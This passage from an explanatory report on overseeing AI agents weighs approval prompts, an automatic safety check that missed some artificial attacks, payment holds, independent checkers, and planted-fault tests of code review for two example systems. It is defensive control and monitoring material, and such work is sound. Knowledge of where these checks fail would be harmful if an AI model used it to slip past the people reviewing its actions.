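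So approvals work best when they are few, informative and about something that matters. The automatic check is a sensible way to handle the rest, but it adds another component that can fail. It missed 7 per cent of a set of artificial attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it, and Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems. Approvals also slow work down. According to Anthropic, business customers who adopted the automatic check submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though keen users may have been the first to adopt it.

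### Which measures come first

For System A, the four-hour hold comes first because it is the only measure here that usually lets the reviewer act before a payment goes out. Without it, she has almost no chance of doing so. The shop should then ensure that its stop procedure reaches the held payments, and after that replace the two components that don't need AI. An independent checker is a good next purchase. Having a person approve every refund would be a poor choice, because it would require 12 or 13 reviewers, who would soon approve by habit. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer, slowing the system when the queue exceeds it, and sending risky cases to people while automatic rules handle the rest. If the checker could rank cases so that the reviewer's 160 included half of the 38 wrong refunds, she would see 19 of them instead of three. She should still pick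 some cases at random, since the ranking will miss whatever the checker misses.

System B already has its most valuable oversight measure, the acceptance step, and the money should go into making that step work. The engineer could approve a plan before the agent starts and then receive the changes in five parts of about 800 lines, each of which she can read in two hours. Interrupting the agent this way gives up some of the speed that made it attractive. The shop could also plant ten faults in the finished code and count how many she finds. Ten is too few for a precise estimate, but if she finds only three, the shop should improve the review before it connects the agent to any live system.
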